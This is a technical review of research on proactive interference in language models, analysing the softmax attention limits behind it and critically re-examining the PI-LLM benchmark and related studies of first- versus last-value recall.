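With n equal competitors, the target's margin over them must grow like ln n to keep its attention constant. This is faster than the square root of ln N, but the two results are compatible because the square-root result is only a lower bound. Its proof considers only the strongest distractor, whereas softmax sums over all of them.

For example, if there are 400 distractors whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, the bound requires a margin of about 3.5 over the average distractor. At that margin the target gets only about 5% of the weight, because the many middling distractors together outweigh it. Reaching 50% requires a margin of about 6.5. If all 400 distractors had the same score, the margin needed for 50% would be ln 400, or about 6.0.

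The square root becomes accurate when the scores are widely spread, which for 400 distractors means a standard deviation well above 3.5. A few top scorers then hold nearly all the weight that goes to distractors, so leaving out the rest makes little difference. Physicists know both regimes from the random energy model, a simple model of disordered matter. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) shows that attention in an untrained network follows the same mathematics, and *Phase Space Attention* (2026) describes the same switch from a sum with many contributors to one dominated by its largest term. In simulations of a related memory network, *Attention over noisy examples* (2026) found that the spread of the scores is the only property of the data that affects the switching point for interchangeable competitors. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026)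 attributes the different growth laws in the literature to differences in how competing scores are distributed.

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove two results that hold for any distribution. If at least m distractors score within D points of the target, the target's share of attention cannot exceed 1/(1 + m · exp(−D)), so the simple formula is a ceiling when the scores are unequal. They also calculate the margin that guarantees the target a given share in the worst case, where every distractor is as close as the margin allows. Guaranteeing the target 95% of attention requires a margin of 2.9 against one distractor and 8.9 against 400.

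### Dispersion in long prompts

A trained model cannot increase its margins indefinitely. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) show that if the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores never exceeds δ, no position can receive more than exp(δ)/n of the weight, where n is the number of positions. Every weight therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows. They prove that such a δ exists for every softmax head that attends to the whole prompt, in every layer, as long as the vocabulary is finite and the layers compute continuous functions.

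To observe the effect, they trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. In the middle of this range, accuracy fell by 16 to 18 points each time the number of items doubled, about as fast as target attention in the logistic example. The similarity may be partly coincidental, because larger sets drawn from the same values also tend to contain items closer to the maximum, which reduces the margin as well as adding competitors.

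The theorem does not establish how long a prompt must be before dispersion matters. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found an average of 5.69 across heads. A head with that value can give a single token at most about 7% of its weight in a file of that length. But the highest value was 14.78, and exp(14.78) is about 2.6 million, far more than 4,000, so the limit does not restrict that head at this length. If retrieval relies on a few unusually sharp heads, the theorem alone cannot explain failures in prompts of a few thousand tokens.

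In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) find that, in a simplified model, the critical factor for amplifying scores to offset dispersion is ln n. With much weaker amplification, all tokens end up with nearly the same vector, and with much stronger amplification, tokens stop exchanging information. The case of n competitors that all score D below the match shows why the factor is logarithmic. Multiplying D by ln n changes their total weight, relative to the match's, from n · exp(−D) to n^(1 − D), which shrinks as n grows if D is above 1.

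### What several heads and layers can add

The calculations so far describe one head, but a model adds the outputs of many heads to the residual stream. If random variation in scores makes each head put weight on a different wrong record, the target's contributions add up while the errors are spread across many records. This helps only if the heads make different errors, and heads that match on content alone all give the four records of "visual art" equal scores.

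Heads that respond to different features can still break such a tie. Suppose one head divides its weight equally among the four values of "visual art", and another among the last four records in the prompt, of which only "seascape" belongs to that key. "Seascape" then receives a total weight of 0.5, and every other value receives at most 0.25. Adding the two heads' weights therefore distinguishes the latest value of "visual art" from the earlier ones, which neither head can do alone.

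Additional layers allow selection in stages. With a margin of 3, a target among 400 competitors receives about 5% of one head's weight. If an early layer instead selects within groups of 20 records and a later layer selects among the 20 results, both with a margin of 3, the target receives about half the weight at each stage, or a quarter overall. This assumes that the early layer already has information about which key to retrieve, which is possible in Wang and Sun's prompts because the instructions list the keys first.

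A single layer is enough for a basic form of lookup, according to *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025). Adding layers also does not remove the limit on what a head can pass on. Bansal and colleagues prove that the target's contribution to a head's output is never larger than its share of the attention weight, so a later stage gains only if some head gives the target a substantial share.

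### Predictions that experiments can check

The theory predicts that neutral filler reduces attention to the target only slightly at first, but that the loss grows as filler accumulates. If filler tokens score 10 points below the target, about 22,000 of them halve target attention, and at 7 points below, about 1,100 do. Replacing distractors with the same amount of neutral filler should therefore restore most of the lost accuracy in prompts of moderate length.

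Interference curves should flatten at both ends on a logarithmic axis. If a long straight section comes from averaging over keys, the curves for individual keys should be steeper than the average. Making the target easier to distinguish should move a curve sideways. For example, adding 0.7 to every margin should double the number of distractors a model tolerates at a given accuracy. The extreme-value bound, treated as a curve with a base rate of zero, is steeper than the logistic curve and falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over a 22-fold increase in distractors. Distinguishing these two curves would take many more trials than Ghaffari and colleagues ran.

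If superseded values have equal attention scores, wrong answers should be spread evenly among them. An excess of early or late values among the errors would mean that position affects the scores. Softmax itself ignores order, so questions about the first and the latest value should be equally hard when the correct value outscores its competitors by the same margin.

If competition for attention is the main cause of retrieval errors, attention to the target should predict those errors better than prompt length does, and raising the target's score inside the network should correct them. Competition in the retrieval heads cannot be the main cause if a model often gives wrong answers while those heads attend strongly to the target.

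## How recall of the latest value falls as updates accumulate

Wang and Sun's test, PI-LLM, measures how often models return the latest value of a key as the number of earlier values grows. Each prompt contains 46 keys, and every key receives the same number of values, from 3 to 400. Each key is the name of a category. Wang and Sun compiled a list of 400 words for each category, all of similar length in tokens, and drew the values at random from that list for every run. They shuffled the records without letting any key appear twice in a row. The prompt ends with one question about the current values of all 46 keys, and accuracy is the share of these values that the model gets right.

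The shortest prompts contain 138 records, 92 of them superseded. The longest contain 18,400, all but 46 of them superseded. Even in the longest prompts, the targets should be easy to find because they are close to the question. If the shuffling is nearly uniform, about 45 records on average follow the last record of a given key. Someone reading backwards would need to read about 200 records, roughly 1% of the longest prompt, to find the latest value of every key.

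The 35 models in the main comparison range in size from 0.6 billion parameters (Qwen3-0.6B) to more than 600 billion (DeepSeek-V3), and include proprietary models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Wang and Sun finished testing in May 2025, so none of these models is recent.

### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters start with perfect accuracy at 3 updates, and smaller models decline fastest. By 400 updates, all but one of the models with 50 to 150 billion parameters have fallen to about 0%, while larger ones keep relatively high accuracy. Between 3 and 400 updates, each doubling of the update count lowers accuracy by a similar number of points, so going from 3 to 6 updates reduces it about as much as going from 200 to 400. Wang and Sun call this decline log-linear and describe it as heading towards zero in every model, though zero is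 a projection for the models that still do well at 400 updates.

When the updates are instead grouped by key, so that every record about visual art precedes the first record about tools, accuracy stays nearly perfect up to an update count that differs between models, then drops abruptly to almost zero. Within a model family, larger models handle more updates before the drop. Wang and Sun interpret the drop as a hard capacity limit.

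Both arrangements have the same number of superseded values and the same prompt length, so these two quantities alone cannot determine accuracy. Blocks provide an extra cue, because a record with a new key directly follows the latest value of the old one. But they also move most targets farther from the question. At 400 updates, 18,000 records follow the latest value of the first key. The sudden drop for nearly all keys suggests a cause that affects the whole answer at once. If the 46 lookups failed independently as their score margins shrank, some keys would fail before others and average accuracy would decline gradually.

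Chattaraj and Raj found a similar decline with shuffled records. They gave 39 models a close copy of the task, with 46 categories and update counts from 3 to 300. Average accuracy for the latest value fell from 94% to 3%, and they too describe the decline as log-linear. At 200 or more updates, however, scores for individual sessions alternated between above 85% and below 5%. At 300 updates, at most about one session in 28 could have scored above 85%, given the 3% average.

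They explain the alternation by winner-take-all competition, in which attention settles on either early or late values. Competition within each lookup would not be enough to produce the alternation. They seem to ask for all categories at once, because they discard sessions in which they could extract answers for fewer than half the categories. If each of 46 answers had an independent 50% chance of being right, session scores would cluster around 50% with a standard deviation of about 7 points and would almost never exceed 85%. The answers in a session must therefore tend to be right or wrong together. One possible reason is that a model's first answers become part of its context, so a model that begins by listing old values may continue to do so.

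### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis can establish

Accuracy cannot exceed 100% or fall below 0%, so no interference curve can be straight along its whole length. If a model fell in a straight line from 100% at 3 updates to 0% at 400, it would lose about 14 points per doubling, and extending that line to 800 updates would give a negative accuracy. Any straight part must be a middle section between a ceiling and a floor. The logistic curve from softmax attention also has such a section.

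The measurements are also too sparse to distinguish most candidate curves. The update counts marked on Wang and Sun's plots roughly double at each step, from 24 to 48, 97 and 197. If a model is still near its ceiling at 12 updates and near zero at 197, only the points at 24, 48 and 97 show how it declines in between, and almost any smooth falling curve would fit them.

Abrupt failures can also average out to a straight line. Suppose each session is perfect up to some update count and completely wrong beyond it, and these breaking points are evenly distributed on the logarithmic axis between 3 and 400. Average accuracy then declines in a straight line. At 35 updates, halfway along the axis, the average is 50% because half of the sessions score 100% and the other half score 0%. Chattaraj and Raj's alternating sessions suggest that this can happen in practice. Plotting the scores of individual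 sessions would show whether a model declines gradually or breaks down at varying points.

The published curves show that errors begin early and keep increasing over a wide range of update counts, with no sign of levelling off at a useful accuracy. This does not establish that each update uses up part of a limited resource. Wang and Sun originally compared the change in errors at high update counts to a phase transition, but in the main text of a later version, from a 2026 workshop, they leave open whether the process is continuous.

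### Prompts near the edge of the context window

Context limits may also affect the right-hand end of the curves. A record in this format takes roughly six to eight tokens, so 18,400 records take between 110,000 and 147,000 tokens. About two thirds of the non-reasoning models have context windows of 128,000 to 131,000 tokens, so the longest prompts may not fit. Wang and Sun report that DeepSeek-V3 could not complete a related experiment with 350 updates per key because it ran out of context.

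This cannot explain most of the decline, because many models have already lost much of their accuracy by 197 updates per key. A prompt at that point has about 9,000 records, or 54,000 to 72,000 tokens, which is well within these windows. But the change over the last step, from 197 to 400 updates, may reflect both interference and prompts at or beyond the limit. The problem could be worse in Chattaraj and Raj's data, because they report windows as short as 8,000 tokens. A prompt with 46 keys would overflow such a window after about 20 to 30 updates per key.

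### The Interference Endurance Score and model size

To compare models by a single number, Wang and Sun define the Interference Endurance Score (IES) as the area under the curve of accuracy against the logarithm of the update count. The score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect accuracy at every count. The logarithm gives the range from 3 to 6 updates as much weight as the range from 200 to 400.

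Models with differently shaped curves can have the same IES. A model whose accuracy declines in a straight line from 100% at 3 updates to 0% at 400 has an IES of 0.5, and so does a model that is perfect up to 35 updates and always wrong afterwards. The second model is far better for someone who needs to track 30 updates.

Wang and Sun then tested whether model size or the length of the context window predicts the score. They sorted 30 non-reasoning models into four size classes, with boundaries at 15, 50 and 150 billion parameters, and fitted a linear regression. Together, the two variables explained 26% of the variance (R² = 0.26). The 2026 version gives the coefficients:

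| Change | Estimated effect on IES | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One size class larger | +0.103 | 0.033 to 0.173 |
| One million more tokens of context window | −0.003 | −0.051 to 0.044 |

The size effect is substantial, about 0.3 from the smallest class to the largest. The window effect is indistinguishable from zero, which is further evidence against overflow as a major cause of the decline. But this estimate depends heavily on the one-third of models whose windows are not around 128,000 tokens.

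In a separate analysis of the 19 models with windows of 128,000 to 131,000 tokens, the rank correlation with size class was 0.673. The paper's text gives this number as the squared correlation, but the plot labels it as the correlation, and only the plot's label is consistent with the reported p-value of 0.0016. Size class therefore accounts for about 45% of the variation in rank, not the 67% that the text implies.

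The size data are also less reliable than they seem. Wang and Sun write that they restricted the regression to open models, but their ranking contains only 30 non-reasoning models, and 11 of those are proprietary. They based the proprietary models' size classes on estimates. For example, they put GPT-4o mini in the smallest class, yet it ranks 7th of 35. GPT-4.1 mini ranks 3rd and the full GPT-4.1 ranks 6th. Among models with published sizes, Llama 3.1 improves steadily from 8B to 70B and 405B, but Qwen3-8B ranks above both Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

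Chattaraj and Raj found almost no relation between size and an equivalent score for the latest value (R² = 0.06). This is weak evidence against an effect of size, because their estimates of model size are implausible. They assign 1,760 billion parameters to GPT-4.1 and also to its mini and nano versions. Their results for Llama models are more useful because the sizes are known. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, the models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters score 1.0, 16.8, 57.1 and 87.1. The 405-billion model scores only 57.2, although it did better than the 70-billion model in Wang and Sun's test. Size seems to matter most among small models, while differences in training may matter more than size among large ones.

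Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest score in their sample, 170.3, or about 91% of the maximum, so recall in a large transformer need not decline steeply before 300 updates. At the other extreme, the reasoning models o1 and o4-mini both score exactly 22.0, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, scores 120.0. If Chattaraj and Raj join their measured points with straight lines, 22.0 is the score of a model that is perfect at 3 updates and always wrong from 10 updates onwards. Such a sudden drop looks more like a procedural failure, such as running out of output tokens, than like interference. Running out of output tokens also kept Wang and Sun from testing reasoning models at high update counts.

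### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, whereas a dense model uses all of them. Wang and Sun report that mixture-of-experts models match or underperform dense models of similar total size, and suggest that this is because they have fewer active parameters. The 2026 version of their paper plots four pairs of models. The table adds each model's place in the IES ranking of 35 models.

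| Mixture-of-experts model | Total and active parameters | Rank | Dense model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B, 17B | 11 | Llama 3.1 405B | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B, 3B | 31 | Qwen3-32B | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B, 22B | 18 | Qwen2.5-72B | 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B, 17B | 33 | Llama 3.1 8B | 30 |

Only the first two pairs are of similar total size, and the two models in each rank close together. Active parameters do not explain the Llama 4 results very well. Maverick and Scout both use 17 billion parameters per token, yet Maverick ranks 22 places higher. Scout also ranks below a dense model with about half as many active parameters. Three of the four pairs compare different generations of a model family, so changes in training could explain the gaps.

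### Asking for fewer keys

To separate interference from prompt length, Wang and Sun ran two further experiments with 125 or 350 updates per key. In the first, they varied the number of keys in the prompt from 2 to 46 and asked the model to report all of them. In the second, they kept all 46 keys in the prompt and varied how many the model had to report, so the prompt length stayed fixed except for the list of keys in the instructions and the question.

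Accuracy declined approximately log-linearly in both experiments, and the curves were nearly identical. They had to agree when the model reports all 46 keys, because both experiments then use the same prompt. The results for fewer keys are more informative. With 125 updates and two queried keys, the prompt has 250 records in the first experiment and 5,750 in the second. Accuracy was similar, so the 5,500 extra records about other keys did little harm. This is good evidence that length alone is not the main problem here, and it agrees with Liu's finding that competing records cause most of the loss in long-context retrieval.

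Wang and Sun attribute the decline in the fixed-length experiment to interference, arguing that the queried keys compete for a limited resource. But the number of superseded values per key never changes in that experiment. Llama 4 Maverick answers almost perfectly when asked for two keys and gets less than 5% right when asked for 46. In both cases, each queried key has at least 124 superseded values, and the number of records is the same. Maverick can therefore select the latest value among more than a hundred old ones, so having many superseded values is not enough to make it fail.

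The scoring rule does not produce this drop. Accuracy is the share of correct values, so a wrong answer for one key does not make the others count as wrong. If Maverick looked up each key independently with nearly 100% accuracy, it would still score nearly 100% on 46 keys. Something about handling many keys at once must make the individual lookups worse, and there are several candidates:

- The instructions name the keys before the records begin. With two named keys, early layers could mark the relevant records as the model reads them. With 46, every record is relevant and the marks no longer narrow the search.
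- The answer consists of up to 46 sentences, each with a key and a value. The model writes the last ones with about 500 tokens of its own text between the records and its current position, which could disturb any mechanism that relies on distance.
- Mistakes may spread within an answer if the model continues a pattern of old values.
- A model may leave out some keys, and Wang and Sun count a missing value as an error.

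Writing 46 answers is not too difficult in itself. When Chattaraj and Raj asked for the first value of each key instead, average accuracy was still 96% at 50 updates. The number of answers seems to reduce accuracy most when the model must also find the latest value.

Only the first candidate resembles the competition for a resource that Wang and Sun propose, and their design cannot distinguish it from the others because the instructions and the question always name the same keys. A better test would tell the model to track all 46 keys but ask for the value of only one, using a separate prompt for each key. If accuracy stayed below 5%, the difficulty would be tracking many keys while reading, whereas if it returned to nearly 100%, the difficulty would be producing many answers.

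### Old values when the question asks for one

Old values cause some errors even when the model has to give only one answer. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly assigned new values to one variable and asked only for its current value. They used unrelated lines to keep prompt length constant. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable had no old values, and its accuracy fell as old values replaced unrelated lines. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. Longer prompts made the errors more frequent.

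Larger models tolerated more updates, but two models with about 70 billion parameters and GPT-4o still made errors with 64 old values. All three answered correctly on every prompt of the same length (320 lines) that contained no overwritten values. With 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it could reason briefly before answering. GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly.

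GPT-4o's failures show that Maverick's success with two keys does not extend to every model. The spacing of the records may also contribute to the difference in results. If the 65 values in a 320-line prompt are evenly distributed, successive values are about five lines apart, compared with an average of 46 records in PI-LLM. A model that recognises the latest value by its position would have a smaller gap between the last two values to rely on in the denser prompt.

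Despite its perfect score here, GPT-5 reached only about half of the maximum in Chattaraj and Raj's test with 46 keys. This fits the idea that the number of requested values matters greatly, but the two tests also differ in other ways, and GPT-5 may have run into output limits in the longer one. *Learning to Forget* (2026) also uses a single key, with up to 30 updates, but it trains its own models on the task, so it does not test whether general-purpose models behave the same way.

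More recent models can still fail when updates depend on one another. Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software logs in which 2,048 operations move items between 16 slots, then asked models what a slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although both got all 40 right when given the final state directly. The model has to follow a chain of moves as well as recall the latest value, because the last line about a slot may record only that it received the contents of another slot.

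### Longer values and the claim of one capacity limit

Wang and Sun also tested longer values, inspired by the finding that people remember fewer items when the words are long. They joined words into single strings, such as "BraqueBasquiatPopart", and kept the update count at 20. At ten words per value, every model scored below 40%. At forty words, accuracy fell below 5% according to the text, although a figure caption gives about 10% for Grok 3. The decline was again roughly log-linear, and some models showed little loss up to four words.

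A much simpler explanation can produce the same numbers. The instructions require the exact string, so one wrong word makes the whole value wrong. Suppose a model gets each word right with a probability of 91%, independently of the others. The chance of a completely correct value is then 0.91 raised to the number of words:

| Words per value | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
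| Exact matches | 91% | 83% | 69% | 57% | 39% | 22% | 9% | 2% |

This model stays below 40% at ten words and below 5% at forty, and its curve is nearly straight between 4 and 25 words on a logarithmic axis. The decline with length can therefore be explained without assuming that longer values use up a limited resource. The calculation does not explain why individual words go wrong, and superseded values may well be the cause. Scoring each word separately would remove the penalty for length, and a control with only one value per key would measure how well the models copy long strings without superseded values.

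Recall declines similarly with more updates, more keys and longer values, which Wang and Sun take as evidence of a single capacity for resisting interference, comparable to human working memory. But curves that fall from a ceiling to a floor tend to look alike on a logarithmic axis, whatever causes the decline. Testing the claim requires specifying how much of one kind of load, such as extra updates, equals a given amount of another, such as longer values.

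A natural way to measure the load would be to count all the superseded values among the queried keys. Two keys with 125 updates each have 248, about the same as the 230 for 46 keys with six updates each, which is near the easy end of the main experiment. With 46 keys and 125 updates each, the total is 5,704. Maverick's results are consistent with this measure. If it is right, increasing the update count from 125 to 350 should also reduce the number of keys a model can handle at a given accuracy by a factor of about 2.8. Wang and Sun have the data to check this, but they only describe the decline as linear at both update counts.

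Chattaraj and Raj argue against a single capacity because a model's score for first values only weakly predicts its score for latest values. Across 39 models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.21 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.49), even though the prompts are identical. The interval allows a moderate relation, and the suspiciously low scores of some reasoning models may have weakened the correlation. Even so, a capacity that limited both kinds of recall equally should have produced a much stronger correlation.

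## Which wrong values are returned, and why the first value is easier to recall than the last

Every superseded value has a known place in the stream, so a wrong answer often shows which earlier record the model returned instead of the target. For example, if a model is asked for the current value of visual art, "Basquiat" is the value just before the target and "Braque" is the first value. Wang and Sun therefore sorted answers by position, dividing each key's sequence of values into 11 equal bins. They counted three other outcomes separately: the correct value, a value that never appeared in the sequence, and no value at all for the key.

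### From near misses to invented values

At low update counts, the few wrong answers are mostly values from just before the target. As the count rises, more of the errors come from much earlier in the stream, and a small but growing share are values that never appeared in it. At the highest counts, Wang and Sun found many of these invented values, but a substantial share of the errors still came from the earliest part of the stream.

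The errors are spread unevenly over the bins. Equal attention scores for all superseded values would spread them evenly, so position must affect some part of the lookup. The errors at low counts are consistent with a boost to attention scores that grows towards the end of the stream, since the record just before the target would get almost the same boost as the target. But that boost would also make the earliest records the weakest competitors, so something else must favour the start of the stream to explain their persistent share of the errors.

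It is less clear how far the errors concentrate on the very first value, because at 400 updates one bin covers about 36 values. In *PI-LLM Bench*, where they distribute their test data, Wang and Sun claim that answers increasingly shift towards the first value as updates accumulate, but they give no figures.

Some models also return old values when the text looks more like real records. Guo and colleagues built 180 ledgers in six domains, with updates that replaced a single value, part of a record or a whole record. Each ledger came in four versions, and each prompt asked for the state after all updates. Qwen2.5-7B returned old values in every domain and for every kind of update. Llama 3.1 8B made fewer errors, and GPT-4o answered all 720 prompts correctly.

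### The same streams with two questions

Recall also works best at the start of the stream. In *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last* (also circulated as *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*), Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models the same streams and asked for either the first value, to test retroactive interference, or the last, to test proactive interference. Each prompt opens with 46 records, one for each key. A line then announces updates, and between 3 and 300 further values per key follow in shuffled order. They ran each model three times at each of six loads.

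| Further values per key | 3 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value correct | 94% | 94% | 96% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Last value correct | 94% | 68% | 45% | 9% | 8% | 3% |

These averages combine the separate means that Chattaraj and Raj give for six reasoning models and 33 others. (In their text, they give first-value accuracy at the highest load as 27%.) The two questions are equally easy at the lowest load. With 50 further values, the models still recall almost every first value but fewer than half of the last ones. First-value recall falls sharply only at 100 or more.

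Each model has two endurance scores, one for first values and one for last values, each measured as the area under the corresponding curve on a logarithmic axis. A perfect model would score about 188 on either. The 39 models average 155 for first values and 85 for last values, and every one scores higher for first values. The two scores have a correlation of only 0.21 across models.

### The case for two mechanisms

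Chattaraj and Raj conclude that the two questions probably test different mechanisms, a distinction they borrow from psychology. On their reading, a model forgets the first value because later values overwrite its weak encoding, and it misses the last value because older values compete with it at recall. As evidence, they cite the low correlation, a difference in the types of error, and the effect of model size, which explains 49% of the variance in first-value scores and 6% in last-value scores.

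Later text cannot overwrite an earlier record within a single pass through a prompt, because it does not change the vectors at that record. When the model fails to recall the first value, the failure must therefore occur when a later token reads the record, so it is a retrieval failure too. Chattaraj and Raj also suggest that small models store features in overlapping directions, so that later values blur the first one. That blurring could occur in the mixture that an attention head reads out, but not in the stored record.

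The low correlation depends heavily on the six reasoning models. Most of them have first-value scores near the top of the sample, but all six have below-average last-value scores. Among the other 33 models, the correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.48, with a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.71. In this group, models that are better at recalling the first value also tend to be better at recalling the last, as we would expect if the two tasks share many of the same mechanisms.

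Leaving out the reasoning models also narrows the disagreement with Wang and Sun about model size. Wang and Sun's regression, which excluded such models, explained 26% of the variance in last-value scores. Chattaraj and Raj's explained 6% with the reasoning models and about 15% without them. Five of the reasoning models are among the 11 largest models in the sample, by the paper's estimates. The remaining difference may come from errors in those estimates.

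### What the wrong answers contain

Chattaraj and Raj sorted 5,409 first-value errors and 9,753 last-value errors into five types. They also break down the first-value errors by load, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Type of error | First value, all loads | First value, 200 and 300 only | Last value, all loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value | 50.8% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the same key | 46.0% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
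| A value of another key | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| A value that never appeared | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| An incomplete value | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

They describe first-value failures as passive, because models most often return no value, and last-value failures as active, because models return old values instead. At high load, however, the two kinds of failure have almost the same mix of errors. The passive pattern comes from lower loads, where models make few errors of any kind. With 3 or 10 further values, 80% of the first-value errors are missing values. Last-value recall starts to fail much earlier as load increases, so a larger share of its errors comes from prompts with many competing values.

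The positions of the wrong values support only part of Chattaraj and Raj's argument. Wrong answers to questions about the first value have an average position of 0.51, where 0 is the start of the sequence and 1 is the end. Chattaraj and Raj call this a bias towards recent values, but picking a wrong value at random would also give an average slightly above 0.5.

At the lowest load, the average position of wrong answers is 0.72 for first-value questions and 0.12 for last-value questions. Some of this difference is expected because errors exclude the correct value. With four values per key, random wrong answers would average 0.67 and 0.33. The first-value errors are therefore close to chance, while the last-value errors come from earlier positions than chance would predict.

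A further 14% of the last-value intrusions are the key's first value. If models picked old values at random, the figure would be roughly 2%, given how the errors are distributed over the six loads. This agrees with Wang and Sun's results for the early bins and is the best evidence in the paper that wrong answers come disproportionately from the start of the stream.

The two studies differ on how often models return invented values. In Wang and Sun's plots, the share of invented values grows with load, but Chattaraj and Raj found that they make up only 0.2% of last-value errors. For Chattaraj and Raj's first-value questions, the share falls from 4.5% at the two lowest loads to 0.1% at the two highest. The word lists may explain part of this difference. Chattaraj and Raj have just 50 to 70 values per category, so a long stream probably contains most of the words a model might guess, and a guess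 would then count as an old value. Wang and Sun's lists are longer, at 400 words, but their longest streams also use the whole list, and invented values were most common at those loads.

Scoring could explain some of the remaining difference between the two rates. Chattaraj and Raj would count a misspelt or shortened value as incomplete, while Wang and Sun have no such category and might count it as invented. Neither rate is a general property of language models, and comparing them would require the same models, streams and scoring rules.

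### Missing values and measurement faults

Explicit refusals explain few of the missing values. Chattaraj and Raj found that 8.6% of the missing last values came from refusals such as "I can't determine that from the provided text", and none of the missing first values did. They suggest that a model can detect the competition between old and new values. But refusals make up less than 4% of all last-value errors. The other values may be missing because the model skipped a key or ran out of output, or because the scoring program failed to recognise the answer.

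giantfish-fly's scoring code for PI-LLM shows how easily the last of these can happen. It looks for a value in a sentence such as "The current value of visual art is seascape" by matching one or two words followed by punctuation or a line break. It would miss a three-word value such as "hard sci fi", which occurs in Chattaraj and Raj's prompts. It is also case-sensitive, so it would count "Seascape" as wrong. Chattaraj and Raj may use different code, but every test that extracts 46 values from free text faces this problem.

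The error table also seems to cover only part of the data. Three runs at the published accuracies would produce about 9,300 first-value errors and 20,000 last-value errors, roughly twice the number in the analysis. If the analysis left out whole sessions, for example because the program could extract too few answers from them, the table may not represent the most severe failures.

Several of the published figures also contradict one another:

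- Llama 3.2 3B recalls 0% of first values at the lowest load and 76% at the highest, according to the detailed results. The main text gives 82% and 4% for the same model. Its endurance score matches the implausible pair, so Chattaraj and Raj kept those results in the analysis. They also report a standard deviation of 5 points at the lowest load, but one model at 0% would raise the standard deviation across 39 models to at least 15.
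- Five of the ten models in the main text's ranking, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, do not appear in the full list of 39.
- Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have exactly the same first-value score, 162.5.
- All six reasoning models, GPT-5 and two small Llama models recall exactly 45 of 46 first values at the second-lowest load. One faulty item in a prompt that every run reused would explain this.

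Chattaraj and Raj note that the standard deviation between their three runs was under 5 points in 90% of cases. If the runs all used the same prompt, this shows that a model repeats its answers, but not that its accuracy would be the same on another stream.

Some prompts were also too long for the models. The highest load has 13,800 updates, which take up at least 80,000 tokens, ten times what the shortest context windows hold. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a window of about 16,000 tokens. If it failed completely from 100 further values onwards, it could score at most 125. It scores 156 for first values, so it must have answered some questions about prompts of 28,000 tokens or more. Its last-value score is only 120. Software that cuts off the end of the stream but keeps the question would produce this gap, because the first values would remain in the prompt and the last ones would be lost.

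These faults make the exact scores unreliable, and truncation could exaggerate the advantage of first values in models with short windows. But truncation cannot explain the whole advantage. The average gap is already 51 points at 50 further values, where the prompt has at most about 19,000 tokens and fits easily into the windows of most of the models.

### Why the first value might be easier

One reason the first value is easier to recall is the layout of the prompt. Chattaraj and Raj put all 46 first values in a separate block, where each key occurs once with no competing values in between. Both questions use the same stream, but a model can answer the first-value question by copying that block, while the last values are scattered among roughly the final 200 records.

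The opening instruction may add to the imbalance. The first-value prompt opens with an instruction to "recall the INITIAL values you learned first", and Chattaraj and Raj describe the last-value prompt as identical except for the final question. If that is literally true, the model is instructed to remember the initial values and then asked about the last ones. Most models still do well at the lowest load, where average accuracy is 94%. At that load, Llama 3.2 1B recalls 74% of first values but only 2% of last values, which would make sense if it followed the opening instruction and ignored the question.

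Layout and instructions cannot fully explain why models return early values. Wang and Sun's streams have no separate block of first values, and their prompts ask for the current values, yet early bins still accounted for a substantial share of the errors.

A more basic reason is that a model can recognise a first value as it reads, but not a last one. The vectors at the first value, "Braque", can encode that no earlier record has this key, and a later token can search for that directly. To find the last value, "seascape", the model has to compare the positions of the records after reading them all, and these may differ only slightly. This would make the last value harder to recall even if attention did not favour early text.

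Chattaraj and Raj attribute the difference to such a preference. They cite research on attention sinks, the first few tokens of a prompt, which receive a large share of attention whatever they contain. They also say that early tokens gain strength because all later tokens can attend to them. Attention sinks would help the first few tokens far more than the 46 opening records, which extend over several hundred tokens. The second claim is misleading as stated, because attending to a token does not change that token's vector. However, later tokens can carry copies of early values, which gives a model more places to find them.

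The two better explanations make different predictions. If the separate block is responsible, scattering the first values among the updates should remove most of their advantage, and putting the final values in a labelled block at the end should improve recall of the last value. If recognition during reading matters most, the first value should stay easy to recall when scattered, and the second and third should be easier to recall than the last, provided that the model can count. giantfish-fly mentions, without figures and apparently about a test with long values, that recalling a value from another position in the order works even worse than recalling the last one. That would be evidence against a general advantage for positions the model can find by counting, but the first value could still be easier to recall because recognising it requires no counting.

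### Reasoning models and newer releases

OpenAI's o1 shows the largest gap between recall of first and last values. It recalls between 98% and 100% of first values at every load, and all last values at the lowest load. With 10 or more further values per key, it gets none of the 46 last values right. Chattaraj and Raj report that the reasoning models with zero scores confidently return a full list of old values, rather than refusing or giving empty answers. They attribute these errors to chain-of-thought reasoning that strengthens early values.

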